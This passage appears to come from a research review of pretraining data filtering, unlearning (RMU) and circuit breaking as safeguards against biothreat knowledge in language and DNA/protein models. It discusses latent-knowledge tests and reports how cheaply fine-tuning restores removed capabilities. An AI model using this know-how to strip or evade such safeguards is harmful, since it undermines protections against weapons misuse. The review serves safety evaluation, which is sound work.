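A model trained with token filtering may show high surprise at a medical sentence even if it has learned the facts, because the filtering directly stops it from learning to write medical words. A few very improbable words can also raise the average surprise. Shilov and colleagues checked for this in their Wikipedia experiment by measuring the surprise of individual tokens. After they deleted the weights reserved for biology, surprise was higher across biology text in general, which suggests a broad loss of knowledge.

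Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on exams, after fine-tuning them on 122,000 multiple-choice questions. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam, the filtered models scored near chance and well below the baseline. They matched the baseline in subjects outside biology and medicine.

Near-chance exam scores can hide large differences in knowledge. The document-filtered model predicted medical text far better than the token-filtered models did, but it also scored near chance on both exams. Rathi and Radford also found that their smaller unfiltered models were too weak for these exams to be informative, even though those models had trained on plenty of medical text. Open-ended questions about health separated the models better. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, token filtering reduced correctness tenfold according to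 the main text and up to twentyfold according to a caption, while document filtering reduced it less.

### Lacking a fact and being unable to use it

O'Brien and colleagues built a test to see whether a filtered model can use target material pasted into its prompt, and found that it can. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers in the target collection. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that anyone could answer with the abstract at hand. The models took the test twice, "closed-book" with only the questions and "open-book" with the abstracts as well.

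Filtered and unfiltered models both did well on the open-book version. Although the filters had removed facts, the filtered models could still read well enough and knew enough ordinary biology to find an answer in a technical passage. But O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions to be trivial to answer from the abstract, so doing well on them doesn't show that a model could combine several papers into a working plan.

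Circuit breaking had nearly the opposite effect. Models trained with it tended to get the questions wrong even when the answer was in the prompt. It can leave an unfiltered model unable to use a fact in its weights, whereas a filtered model can use a fact it never learned once someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining the two methods for this reason. The combination still failed when they fine-tuned the model on target papers and then gave it the open-book test.

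Token filtering may also damage a model's ability to use facts. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models repeated medical terms from the prompt but almost always misused them. Their filtering had removed nearly all of medicine, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed a narrower subject and kept much of the biology around it. A model that has never learned what "catheter" means will probably be less able to use the information in a medical paper.

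How much the open-book result matters for safety depends on how people use models. O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model with a search tool would add little danger because its user could run the same searches. Kyle O'Brien, the paper's first author, has since called this a mistake that came from thinking of models as chatbots. AI agents now do a great deal of work even for people who already have the skills and information, and filtering the training data doesn't stop an agent from looking things up.

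### Weak tests and small models

All of these experiments use stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. WMDP-Bio tests facts, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that building a weapon may take other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because their models were too small to show any dangerous skill. To address the objection that quizzes prove little, they used several kinds of test, from predicting medical text to giving free-form answers, and the results broadly agree.

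A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues gives a more specific reason to distrust the quizzes. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with false information, then added the results to the midtraining data of filtered models to try to make them even worse at the subject. On most of their tests, scores were more likely to go up. False statements should not teach a model true facts, so they suspect that text in the style of biology made the models better at exploiting cues in the tests. If so, part of the gap between filtered and unfiltered models could come from familiarity with the style of biology texts.

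Correct answers on WMDP could also be misleading, because a model could get some of the questions right and still be ignorant of everything the filter was meant to catch. *SHRED* (2026), which presents an unlearning method, examined whether the questions depend on the papers supplied with the benchmark by searching those papers for long words from each correct answer. At least one word turned up for 92.9 percent of the biology questions, but many of the matches were coincidences. The paper concludes that a substantial share of WMDP questions rely on knowledge from outside the supplied papers. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from those same papers, so their filter was less likely to remove the text behind such questions.

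Size is a more serious limitation. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their baseline passed 50 percent on the full benchmark, and it scored only 43 percent on the robust test. OLMo-2 7B, an openly released model of about the same size, scores 58 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 65. A filter has less to remove from a weak model, and this baseline may have learned only the most common facts about the subject. The experiment cannot show what a filter would do to a model that could have learned the rest.

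Rathi and Radford's trend is the best available reply because it favours filtering, but it covers only models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. *DETER*, whose largest model has 1.03 billion, does not extend its medical results to larger models or to dangerous subjects. The pattern also appears in models of protein sequences, where *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a larger loss on viral proteins than on others.

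Rathi and Radford concede that much larger models might learn dangerous skills from the few documents that a filter misses, or from examples in a prompt, which would reverse the trend. They think filtering would still help, because a model without ready knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length in writing, giving monitoring software more text in which to notice the problem. They concede quite a lot here, because this argument relies on a monitor to stop the model and no longer on the model's ignorance. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether models can develop unsafe abilities from harmless data alone.

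### The cost to ordinary biology

Filters that remove dangerous biology can also remove biology that doctors and researchers need. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, has given this as a reason the company decided against relying on filtering to prevent misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. According to Wei, removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do, and broader filters had mixed results. Wei expects that an effective filter would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists.

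Kyle O'Brien objected that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to judge this. Wei did not explain how carefully the company had built its filters, which tests it had used, or whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. O'Brien considers replacement especially important. In the *Deep Ignorance* project, replacing the flagged documents with more general biology prevented most of the loss.

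The published results partly support both views. When Chen and colleagues made their filter stricter, the main losses were in harmless chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, scores in these subjects did not drop significantly, but the score on weapons questions was still above chance. This fits Wei's description of narrow filters. Rathi and Radford's token filters lowered medicine scores to near chance while reducing biology scores slightly. That result is closer to O'Brien's view, but it comes from much smaller models.

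O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering did little harm to their models' knowledge of high-school and college biology. But they left MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions out of that measure because these overlap with the target topic. If a model loses ordinary virology, the test of the target topic therefore counts this as success, and the biology measure misses the damage, even though a vaccine researcher using the model would notice it. The documents removed by their two-stage filter included a study of patients with hepatitis B, a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, and an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* criticises the approach for discarding many harmless documents. It also predicts problems in fields such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the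 same knowledge.

O'Brien proposes avoiding the trade-off with two models. The developer would train one on filtered data for the general public, then train a copy of it on the removed material and offer that copy only to registered users, such as biologists. Rathi and Radford think a developer could make such a copy fairly cheaply, but that doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. The proposal would not address Wei's concern about agents, because the public model could still look up what it had never learned.

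They disagree partly because they have different kinds of model in mind. Anthropic keeps its weights private and can screen what users ask and what its models answer, so it can leave more knowledge in the weights. O'Brien is mainly concerned with models whose weights anyone can download, where users can remove such safeguards. Wei also accepts that filtering might be worthwhile for subjects with little legitimate use outside a small group, such as research on how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers.

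## Latent knowledge and how to test for it

A filtered model that scores at chance on questions about the removed material may still hold some of it in its weights. To check, researchers fit probes to the model's activations or train it further, but either method can supply the missing knowledge. If the model gives 1874 as the year of the Treaty of Lindmark after further training on treaty histories, the date may already have been in its weights or may have come from the histories.

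### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They fitted probes to the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. They then made up a control task with the same 45 labels, in which each distinct word gets a label at random and keeps it wherever it appears. Nothing about the language predicts these labels, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

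selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real labels right and 71.2 percent of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could learn almost any labelling, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as inconclusive, because the probe may have used either the property of interest or an irrelevant feature.

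Later researchers questioned the random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. Its prompt-based probe got 74.48 percent of the random labels right, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested otherwise.

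A control is most useful when it targets a shortcut that a probe might rely on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would restore the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The average margin was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

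Fitting a probe to some treaties and testing it on others prevents memorisation, but the probe may still rely on a shortcut, such as true dates tending to be later than false ones in the question set. The most direct check is to fit the same kind of probe to a model that cannot have learned about treaties. That probe will pick up the shortcut too, so only the difference between the two scores is evidence of knowledge. Even then, the first model may have inferred the dates from related material instead of storing them.

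A low probe score does not show that the knowledge is gone, either. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, discuss models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on target text towards a random direction. Probes on these models score poorly, but carefully constructed prompts can still bring out the knowledge. A probe reads activations, and information can be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations that a given question produces.

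### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should be no different from what they would have been had the right answer been 1949, apart from random variation in training. Formally, let *Y* be the correct answer, θ the weights after the original training, and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

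*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells an observer about the other.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another and split them at random into two sets, *T* and *V*. They then train the model on *T* and measure its accuracy on *V*. Training on *T* can't teach the model the facts in *V*, but if unlearning has given the model a general tendency to answer questions about these facts wrongly, the training may undo that tendency for both sets.

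Suppose a researcher writes 800 multiple-choice questions, each asking for the year of a different treaty. The four options are only a few years apart, so a general sense of history does not help. The researcher trains three models on 640 of the questions and tests them on the other 160.

| Model | Score on the 160 before training | Score on the 160 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 80% | 82% |
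| Baseline after unlearning | 27% | 74% |
| Filtered model | 26% | 28% |

Before training, the last two models do equally badly on the test questions. Afterwards, the unlearned model gets 74 percent of them right. The 640 training answers could not have taught it the 160 dates in the test, so most of those dates must already have been in its weights. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate divides a model's final score by the original model's score after the same training. For the unlearned model this is 74/82, or 90 percent.

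The filtered model's recovery rate is 28/82, or 34 percent, only slightly above the 25/82, or 30 percent, that guessing alone would give. Subtracting the 25 points expected by chance from both the numerator and the denominator gives 49/57, or 86 percent, for the unlearned model and 3/57, or 5 percent, for the filtered one. With 160 questions, the standard error of a score from guessing is 3.4 points, so the filtered model's result is consistent with guessing.

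The test fails if the facts are linked. For example, one of the 640 questions might state that a toll agreement expired in 1884, ten years after the Treaty of Lindmark. A model could then learn the treaty's date during the test. To check for such links, Deeb and Roger paired random names with random birth years, then took a model that had never seen these pairs and trained it on some of them. The highest score they could get on the rest was 31.2 percent, only slightly above chance. Some of the excess is probably luck, since this was the best result.

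They then applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, to Llama 3 8B. The facts came from a list of twentieth-century events, a general exam and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each training set had 628 questions and each test set had 157. For all three methods, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent when the method did little damage to the model's other knowledge, so most of the facts that the models seemed to have lost were still in their weights.

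The result was different for the random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught to the model by fine-tuning before applying the same unlearning methods. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, close to what guessing could produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make them easier to remove. If so, researchers who test unlearning on facts planted by fine-tuning will overestimate how well their method works on ordinary knowledge.

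A model might also hide individual facts rather than a whole subject. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a model by suppressing some people's birthdays while preserving others'. Its accuracy was 35 percent on the suppressed birthdays and 82 percent on the rest. Training on part of the suppressed set brought accuracy on the remainder back to 83 percent. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that this test could still miss facts hidden in separate parts of a network. The test also suits isolated facts much better than skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent halves.

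### Training on unrelated text

When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on unrelated text (Wikipedia articles), the effects of circuit breaking wore off but the effects of filtering lasted. This difference is partly due to how circuit breaking works.

Circuit breaking adds small sets of trainable weights to several layers of a finished model. Training aims to preserve the model's activations on harmless text and to make its activations on target text orthogonal to the original ones, so that they have no component in the same direction. Later layers then cannot use the information they normally would, and the model's answers become incoherent. The original weights remain unchanged, along with any facts they hold.

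A strengthened version, which also trained the model to withstand deliberate disturbances of its activations, wore off quickly too. The filtered models, which serve as a control, trained on the same articles and gained nothing, so the circuit-broken models must already have known the answers rather than learned them from the articles.

The result is less informative about the filtered models themselves. Nobody had trained them to suppress anything, so the Wikipedia articles had no suppression to undo. If a few facts had leaked through the filter and become latent, like the treaty date in the almanac, training on unrelated articles would probably have left them latent. So although recovering knowledge in this test is strong evidence that a model had it, failing to recover it is only weak evidence that the model did not.

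Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues shows that a test can easily create the effect it measures. They searched for changes to the activations that made a model answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied those changes while it answered others. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, even in filtered models, but not on fill-in questions. They suspect that the changes taught the models general tricks for choosing among options. If they had used only multiple-choice questions, they might have mistaken the improvement for latent knowledge of biology.

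### How quickly the target topic returns

In their hardest test, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models directly on papers about the target topic. The filtered models resisted this training much longer than the circuit-broken ones, in tests of up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. This test teaches the topic, so a filtered model that eventually answers correctly may have learned the answers from the papers. The slow pace is more informative, because suppressed knowledge should have come back about as fast as it did in the circuit-broken models.

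Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model must train on before it predicts such text as well as the unfiltered baseline. In their largest models, undoing RMU took 13 times fewer tokens than undoing token removal and 3 times fewer than undoing loss masking. The RMU model's loss on medical text started much higher than that of the filtered models, then dropped steeply almost as soon as training began, while the filtered models improved gradually. One would expect a steep early drop if the training removes a disturbance that was hiding the model's knowledge.

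However, Rathi and Radford needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to undo document filtering as to undo RMU, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold advantage for document filtering over unlearning. The experiments differ in topic, model size and unlearning method, but the choice of measure may matter most. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts, while Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which depends partly on vocabulary and style.

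*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) filters out the topic and also suppresses it throughout pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most heavily medical documents, which made up 20 percent of the corpus's tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text. Gradient ascent reverses normal training by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting that text. The ordinary steps maintain the model's other abilities.

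Glarou and Jaggi then trained the models on medical papers and counted the tokens each needed to match an unfiltered baseline. At 1.03 billion weights, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens and the DETER model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million weights, the ratio was only about 3. Applying RMU to a model already trained on filtered data raised the requirement to only 0.15 million tokens at the largest size. Rathi and Radford compared RMU with filtering instead of combining the two, so their result does not conflict with this one.

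All these amounts are small. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01 percent of the DETER model's pretraining data, and every method failed within the budget that Glarou and Jaggi allowed. The filtered model's 0.10 million tokens equal about 80 average web documents, too little to cover more than a tiny part of medicine. Much of what the model learned was probably the style of medical papers. The unfiltered baseline had learned from educational web pages and got no further training on such papers, so the filtered model could catch up partly by learning something the baseline also lacked. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate avoids this problem by giving the original model the same further training.

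*DETER* also shows that relearning speed measures more than ignorance. Filtering alone prevents the model from learning anything from the removed documents, yet the DETER model takes 20 times longer to catch up than with filtering alone. It may have less medical knowledge left from documents the filter missed, or its weights may have become harder to adapt to medicine. Glarou and Jaggi leave this question to future work.

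The initial level of surprise can be just as misleading. An optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, and DETER keeps separate averages for its ordinary and its suppression steps. Suppression looked far stronger in a small model where both kinds of step shared the same averages. Its average penalty on medical papers was 10.99 above the baseline, compared with 0.47 for the model with separate averages. But it caught up about as quickly as that model, because nearly all of the extra penalty vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

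### Evo 2 and the viruses it was not trained on

The main evidence that filtering doesn't last comes from models of biological sequences. Evo 2 is a DNA model that predicts the next letter of a genome. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

Boyi Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They fine-tuned the model on viruses from one genus, a group of closely related species, but held back one species. In less than an hour on a single chip, the model learned to predict the missing species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training data. When they held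 back a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, the model improved much more slowly. Its predictions of the missing genus improved by about 20 percent in one family and did not improve significantly in another.

This resembles Deeb and Roger's test, but the training and test sets are not independent. Species in the same genus have similar genomes, so the training data contained much of what the model needed to predict the missing species. The weaker results for a missing genus suggest that most of the improvement came from this similarity. If Evo 2 had latent knowledge of these viruses, training on their more distant relatives should have recovered more of it.

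A second test used laboratory measurements of how thousands of individual mutations affect the proteins of certain viruses. Researchers rank the mutations by measured effect and by the probability a model assigns them, then compute the correlation between the two rankings, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match. Evo 2's correlation was 0.034, and fine-tuning on viral genomes raised it to 0.164. But a linear probe on the original model reached between 0.151 and 0.159 on nearly the same data, about as good as ESM-2, a protein model whose training data included these viruses.

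Wei, Siegel and Henderson conclude in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that in some cases the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone in the first place". The controls support a weaker claim. Boyi Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to Evo 2 and to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that they say had no training on DNA sequences. The best Evo 2 probe's correlation was 52.8 percent higher, which puts Llama's at about 0.10. A probe on a model with no relevant knowledge therefore reached around two thirds of Evo 2's correlation, presumably by learning from its own training examples. Those examples included 400 mutations from each of the 14 datasets later used to test it. A stricter test would have kept whole viruses out of the probe's training examples.

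The remaining third came from something Evo 2 had learned, but that may not be knowledge of the removed viruses. The same chemistry applies to all proteins, and a model trained on the genomes of bacteria, plants and animals may learn which changes tend to damage a protein. The same uncertainty applies to a probe that predicted how severe different strains of influenza are in mice. Its predictions reached a correlation of 0.46, 77 percent above the best Llama result. All the strains belong to one type of virus, so many of the test strains probably had close relatives among the examples used to train the probe.

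There is also no version of Evo 2 trained with the viruses included, so nobody knows how much difference the filter made. ESM-2 is a poor substitute because it has a different design and is fairly weak on viral proteins. Wei, Siegel and Henderson add that predictions with correlations this low are far too unreliable for misuse.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, used a better control for fine-tuning. They trained one copy of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and another on viruses that infect bacteria, a group the original filter had kept. They measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the model's average penalty in bits. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. On 12 human viruses that neither copy had trained on, median perplexity was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the copy trained on bacterial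 viruses and 3.55 for the copy trained on human viruses.

The difference between the two copies was not statistically significant. But the second copy's perplexity on the genomes it had trained on fell from 3.84 to 2.16, so most of its improvement was specific to those genomes. Black and colleagues had first shortened the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may have damaged the model, so some of the improvement in both copies may have come from repairing that damage.

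They also tested whether the models could pick out the mutations that help an unfamiliar virus evade antibodies. The copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, while the original and the other copy did no better than chance. A specialised tool scored 0.8. Training on human viruses taught the model a little that carried over to a new virus.

### Protein models with an unfiltered baseline

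*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) provides the comparison that the work on Evo 2 lacked. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The models have the same design as ESM-2 and learn by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences.

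Filtering made a clear difference on the mutation test only in the two largest models. It lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.068 in the model with 650 million weights and by 0.124 in the one with 3 billion. In the largest model, retroviruses were the only family with a clear loss.

Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every size. For the largest model, the computation would cost between 47 and 79 dollars at current rental prices. The cost rose with size, and the smallest models had caught up by the first measurement. The same researchers estimate that undoing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' language model would also cost less than 100 dollars if the attacker already had suitable text. A safeguard can therefore be cheap to remove even if it lasts ten times longer than the alternatives.

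In one part of the study, the researchers fitted a probe to predict which parts of a protein touch each other when it folds. They fitted it to 20 proteins, none of them viral, so it could not have learned about viruses from its examples. The probe was 2.8 percentage points less accurate on viral proteins with the largest filtered model than with the unfiltered one, but slightly more accurate on other proteins. So filtering changed the model's internal representation of viral proteins, though only modestly, as well as its outputs.

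The researchers also fine-tuned the largest filtered model and the unfiltered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. The filtered model's correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, and the unfiltered model's rose from about 0.26 to about 0.31. Since both improved, most of the filtered model's gain was a general improvement at judging mutations rather than a recovery of latent knowledge about viruses. The gain closed 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score, but the gap between the two models after fine-tuning was only about a fifth smaller than before, down from 0.116 to 0.091.

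### Retained knowledge, shared structure or new learning

Three explanations could account for the performance these biological models recovered. The filtered models may have kept knowledge of viruses, applied what they knew about other organisms, or learned about viruses easily during the test.

The evidence for retained knowledge is the weakest. Evo 2's developers may have missed some viral sequences, but all the results can be explained without assuming they did. The protein researchers defined viral proteins by their official classification and, in their strictest filter, also removed close relatives from other organisms. This method leaves much less room for leakage than filtering web text does.

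Shared structure clearly plays a part. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered ones improved by 0.196 on mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without any viral proteins still improved by 0.071, or 36 percent as much. This is a form of reconstruction, and no filter aimed at viruses could prevent it without also removing much of ordinary biology. But when the researchers removed only some viral families, the damage was mostly confined to those families, so the models could not make up for the loss by training on the remaining viruses.

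New learning probably explains most of the recovery after fine-tuning. Viral proteins made up about 0.9 percent of the sequences in the full corpus, so if they were of average length, the unfiltered model trained on roughly 2.8 billion viral tokens. In the case that required the most data, the largest filtered model needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion viral tokens to catch up, a substantial fraction of that amount. Its head start is no larger than expected from a model already trained on other proteins. By contrast, Deeb and Roger's unlearned models regained most of their lost facts after training on 628 questions about other things.

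On this reading, the recovery took few resources because the missing subject was small. The sequences were also public and ready to use, and the protein researchers left the work of finding and preparing them out of their estimate. They caution that this omission may not be reasonable for other subjects, where collecting the removed material could be harder than training on it.

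## Reconstructing what was removed from what remains

The protein models trained without viral data still learned something about viral mutations from the proteins of other organisms. How much of a removed subject a model can reconstruct depends on how far the remaining documents narrow down the answer and whether the model combines them.

### Measuring what the kept documents reveal

Conditional entropy measures how much uncertainty about one thing remains for someone who knows another. Let *Y* be a removed fact and *k* the documents that the developer kept. An ideal reader of those documents would give each possible answer *y* some probability *p*(*y* | *k*), and the remaining uncertainty in bits is

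*H*(*Y* | *k*) = −Σ *p*(*y* | *k*) log₂ *p*(*y* | *k*),

where the sum covers every possible answer.

Suppose the kept documents show only which century the Treaty of Lindmark dates from. If all 100 years are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Suppose the developer also kept tax records showing that the war lasted through 1871 and was over by the start of 1876. That leaves four years, 1872 to 1875, and an uncertainty of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The tax records supply 4.6 bits without mentioning the treaty, and they raise the chance of guessing the year correctly from 1 in 100 to 1 in 4.

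A model's penalty during pretraining is in the same unit. Averaged over many removed facts, a filtered model's penalty on the answers should not fall below the conditional entropy unless the model has another source, such as a document the filter missed. Nobody can compute this limit for a real corpus, because no ideal reader exists.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a model will find the answer. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but a beginner who has memorised the rules often can't work out what that move is.

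### Inferring a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could infer a fact from hints scattered across its training documents. They replaced the names of five large cities, including Paris and Tokyo, with meaningless ones such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short examples giving the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known city. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, and they added random errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

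A single distance, such as the one from Sydney, only places City 50337 somewhere on a huge circle, which includes many towns. Three accurate distances usually narrow this to one point, so the examples together determine the city.

When asked which city the name stood for, the models answered correctly 56 percent of the time, averaged over ten training runs. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57 percent when the other options came from neighbouring countries. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them. None of the models wrote out any reasoning in these tests. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the city during training rather than while answering.

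Some of their other tasks required many more examples per fact. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90 percent confidence. The researchers trained each model on flips of one coin, with one flip per example, then used the model's probabilities to guess which coin it was. They were right for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. Models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could also write down simple functions, such as *x* + 14, but struggled with more complex ones.

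The city experiment is an easy test of reconstruction, because GPT-3.5 already knew a lot about Paris and lacked only the link between Paris and a made-up name. If a developer had removed every mention of Paris from the pretraining data, the model might have inferred from the distances that a large city lay at a certain spot in northern France, but it could not have worked out the city's name from them.

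The clues were also unusually concentrated, with 5,045 training examples for each city and no irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that inference could be harder in pretraining, where the clues are scattered among unrelated text, although the greater variety might help. In 2024 they thought the models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models. Both are long out of date, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

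Many reconstructions also require a model to combine separate facts. If one document names A's father as B and another names B's teacher as C, a model needs both facts to work out who taught A's father. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) finds that models can learn to do this without writing out the steps, but only with a lot of training data. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related inference, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to interpret examples of behaviour it sees later.

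### Passages that models complete after their removal

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed exact passages instead of a topic. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. In experiments of this kind, the new models still completed up to about 40 percent of the deleted passages word for word.

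Most of this is probably closer to leakage than to inference. Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for text similar to a random selection of the surviving passages and found near-copies of every one. The deletion had missed these copies because they differed slightly from the original.

A stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a target passage, reduced the share to about 1 percent. The models could still complete famous quotations under the weaker filter, but under the stricter one they completed mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no passage that a model had recreated without either a near-copy or a recognisable pattern to work from.

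The 40 percent figure does not apply to ordinary text, because the experiment began with passages that a model had already memorised. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the test on a different model with about 1 billion weights and found that many such passages were software licences and other boilerplate. The web contains a huge number of slightly different copies of these.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can reconstruct a complete text from damaged copies. They chose passages of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have trained on, such as part of a news article. They made up to 2,000 copies of each, replaced many of the tokens in every copy at random, and fine-tuned models on the results. Even a model with 0.5 billion weights could then reproduce one of the originals exactly when each token had a 50 percent chance of replacement. At that rate,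 each original token would survive in about 1,000 of 2,000 copies, while the random replacements would differ from copy to copy.

Another method worked much less well. The researchers cut a passage into short overlapping pieces and surrounded each piece with random tokens. Like the copies in the other method, these determined the full text, and a person could have put it back together, but the models mostly failed when the pieces were 25 tokens long.

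### Grammar from related constructions

Linguists have studied reconstruction longer than AI safety researchers have, because children seem to learn rules that they rarely or never hear in use. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) distinguishes direct evidence, meaning examples of a construction, from indirect evidence, from which a learner must infer that the construction is acceptable. Removing a construction from a corpus leaves only indirect evidence.

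Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus of 100 million words. These phrases are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. The researchers found and removed 2,448 of them, about one in every 5,000 utterances. They then repeated other text to keep the corpus the same size and trained small models on it from scratch.

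The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not appear in the corpus. A model got an item right only if it preferred the correct phrase to all four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". The score was adjusted for how common the individual words were. Models trained on the full corpus got about 70 percent right, and models trained on no such phrases got 47 percent.

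A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20 percent of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 percent, which treats the four comparisons as independent, but the same correct phrase appears in all four. Even against the higher figure, the baseline scored 50 points above chance and the filtered models scored 27.

Examples missed during removal probably don't explain the result. In one control, Misra and Mahowald replaced the removed phrases with a scrambled form, like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this corpus scored about 43 percent on the real construction, which they had never seen, and only 37 percent on the scrambled one, despite having seen it many times. They must therefore have learned something about the real construction from other English phrases.

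Some of that support came from phrases such as "a few days is all we need", which also treat a plural amount as a single thing. When the researchers removed these too, the models' estimated likelihood of the missing construction fell by 36.5 percent on average. Removing an equal amount of other text did little harm.

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a broader series of experiments, which Patil, Jumelet and colleagues published as *Filtered Corpus Training* the same year. They removed one construction at a time and trained new models on the rest. In one case, they removed sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, as in "the keys to the cabinet are here". The filtering had little effect on the models' judgements of which sentences were grammatical.

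*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studies this kind of generalisation with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. A developer could in principle use the same approach to find the clues that a topic filter leaves in the data. But grammar is an easy case for reconstruction, because almost every sentence in a corpus is evidence about it.

### What history models do beyond their cutoff

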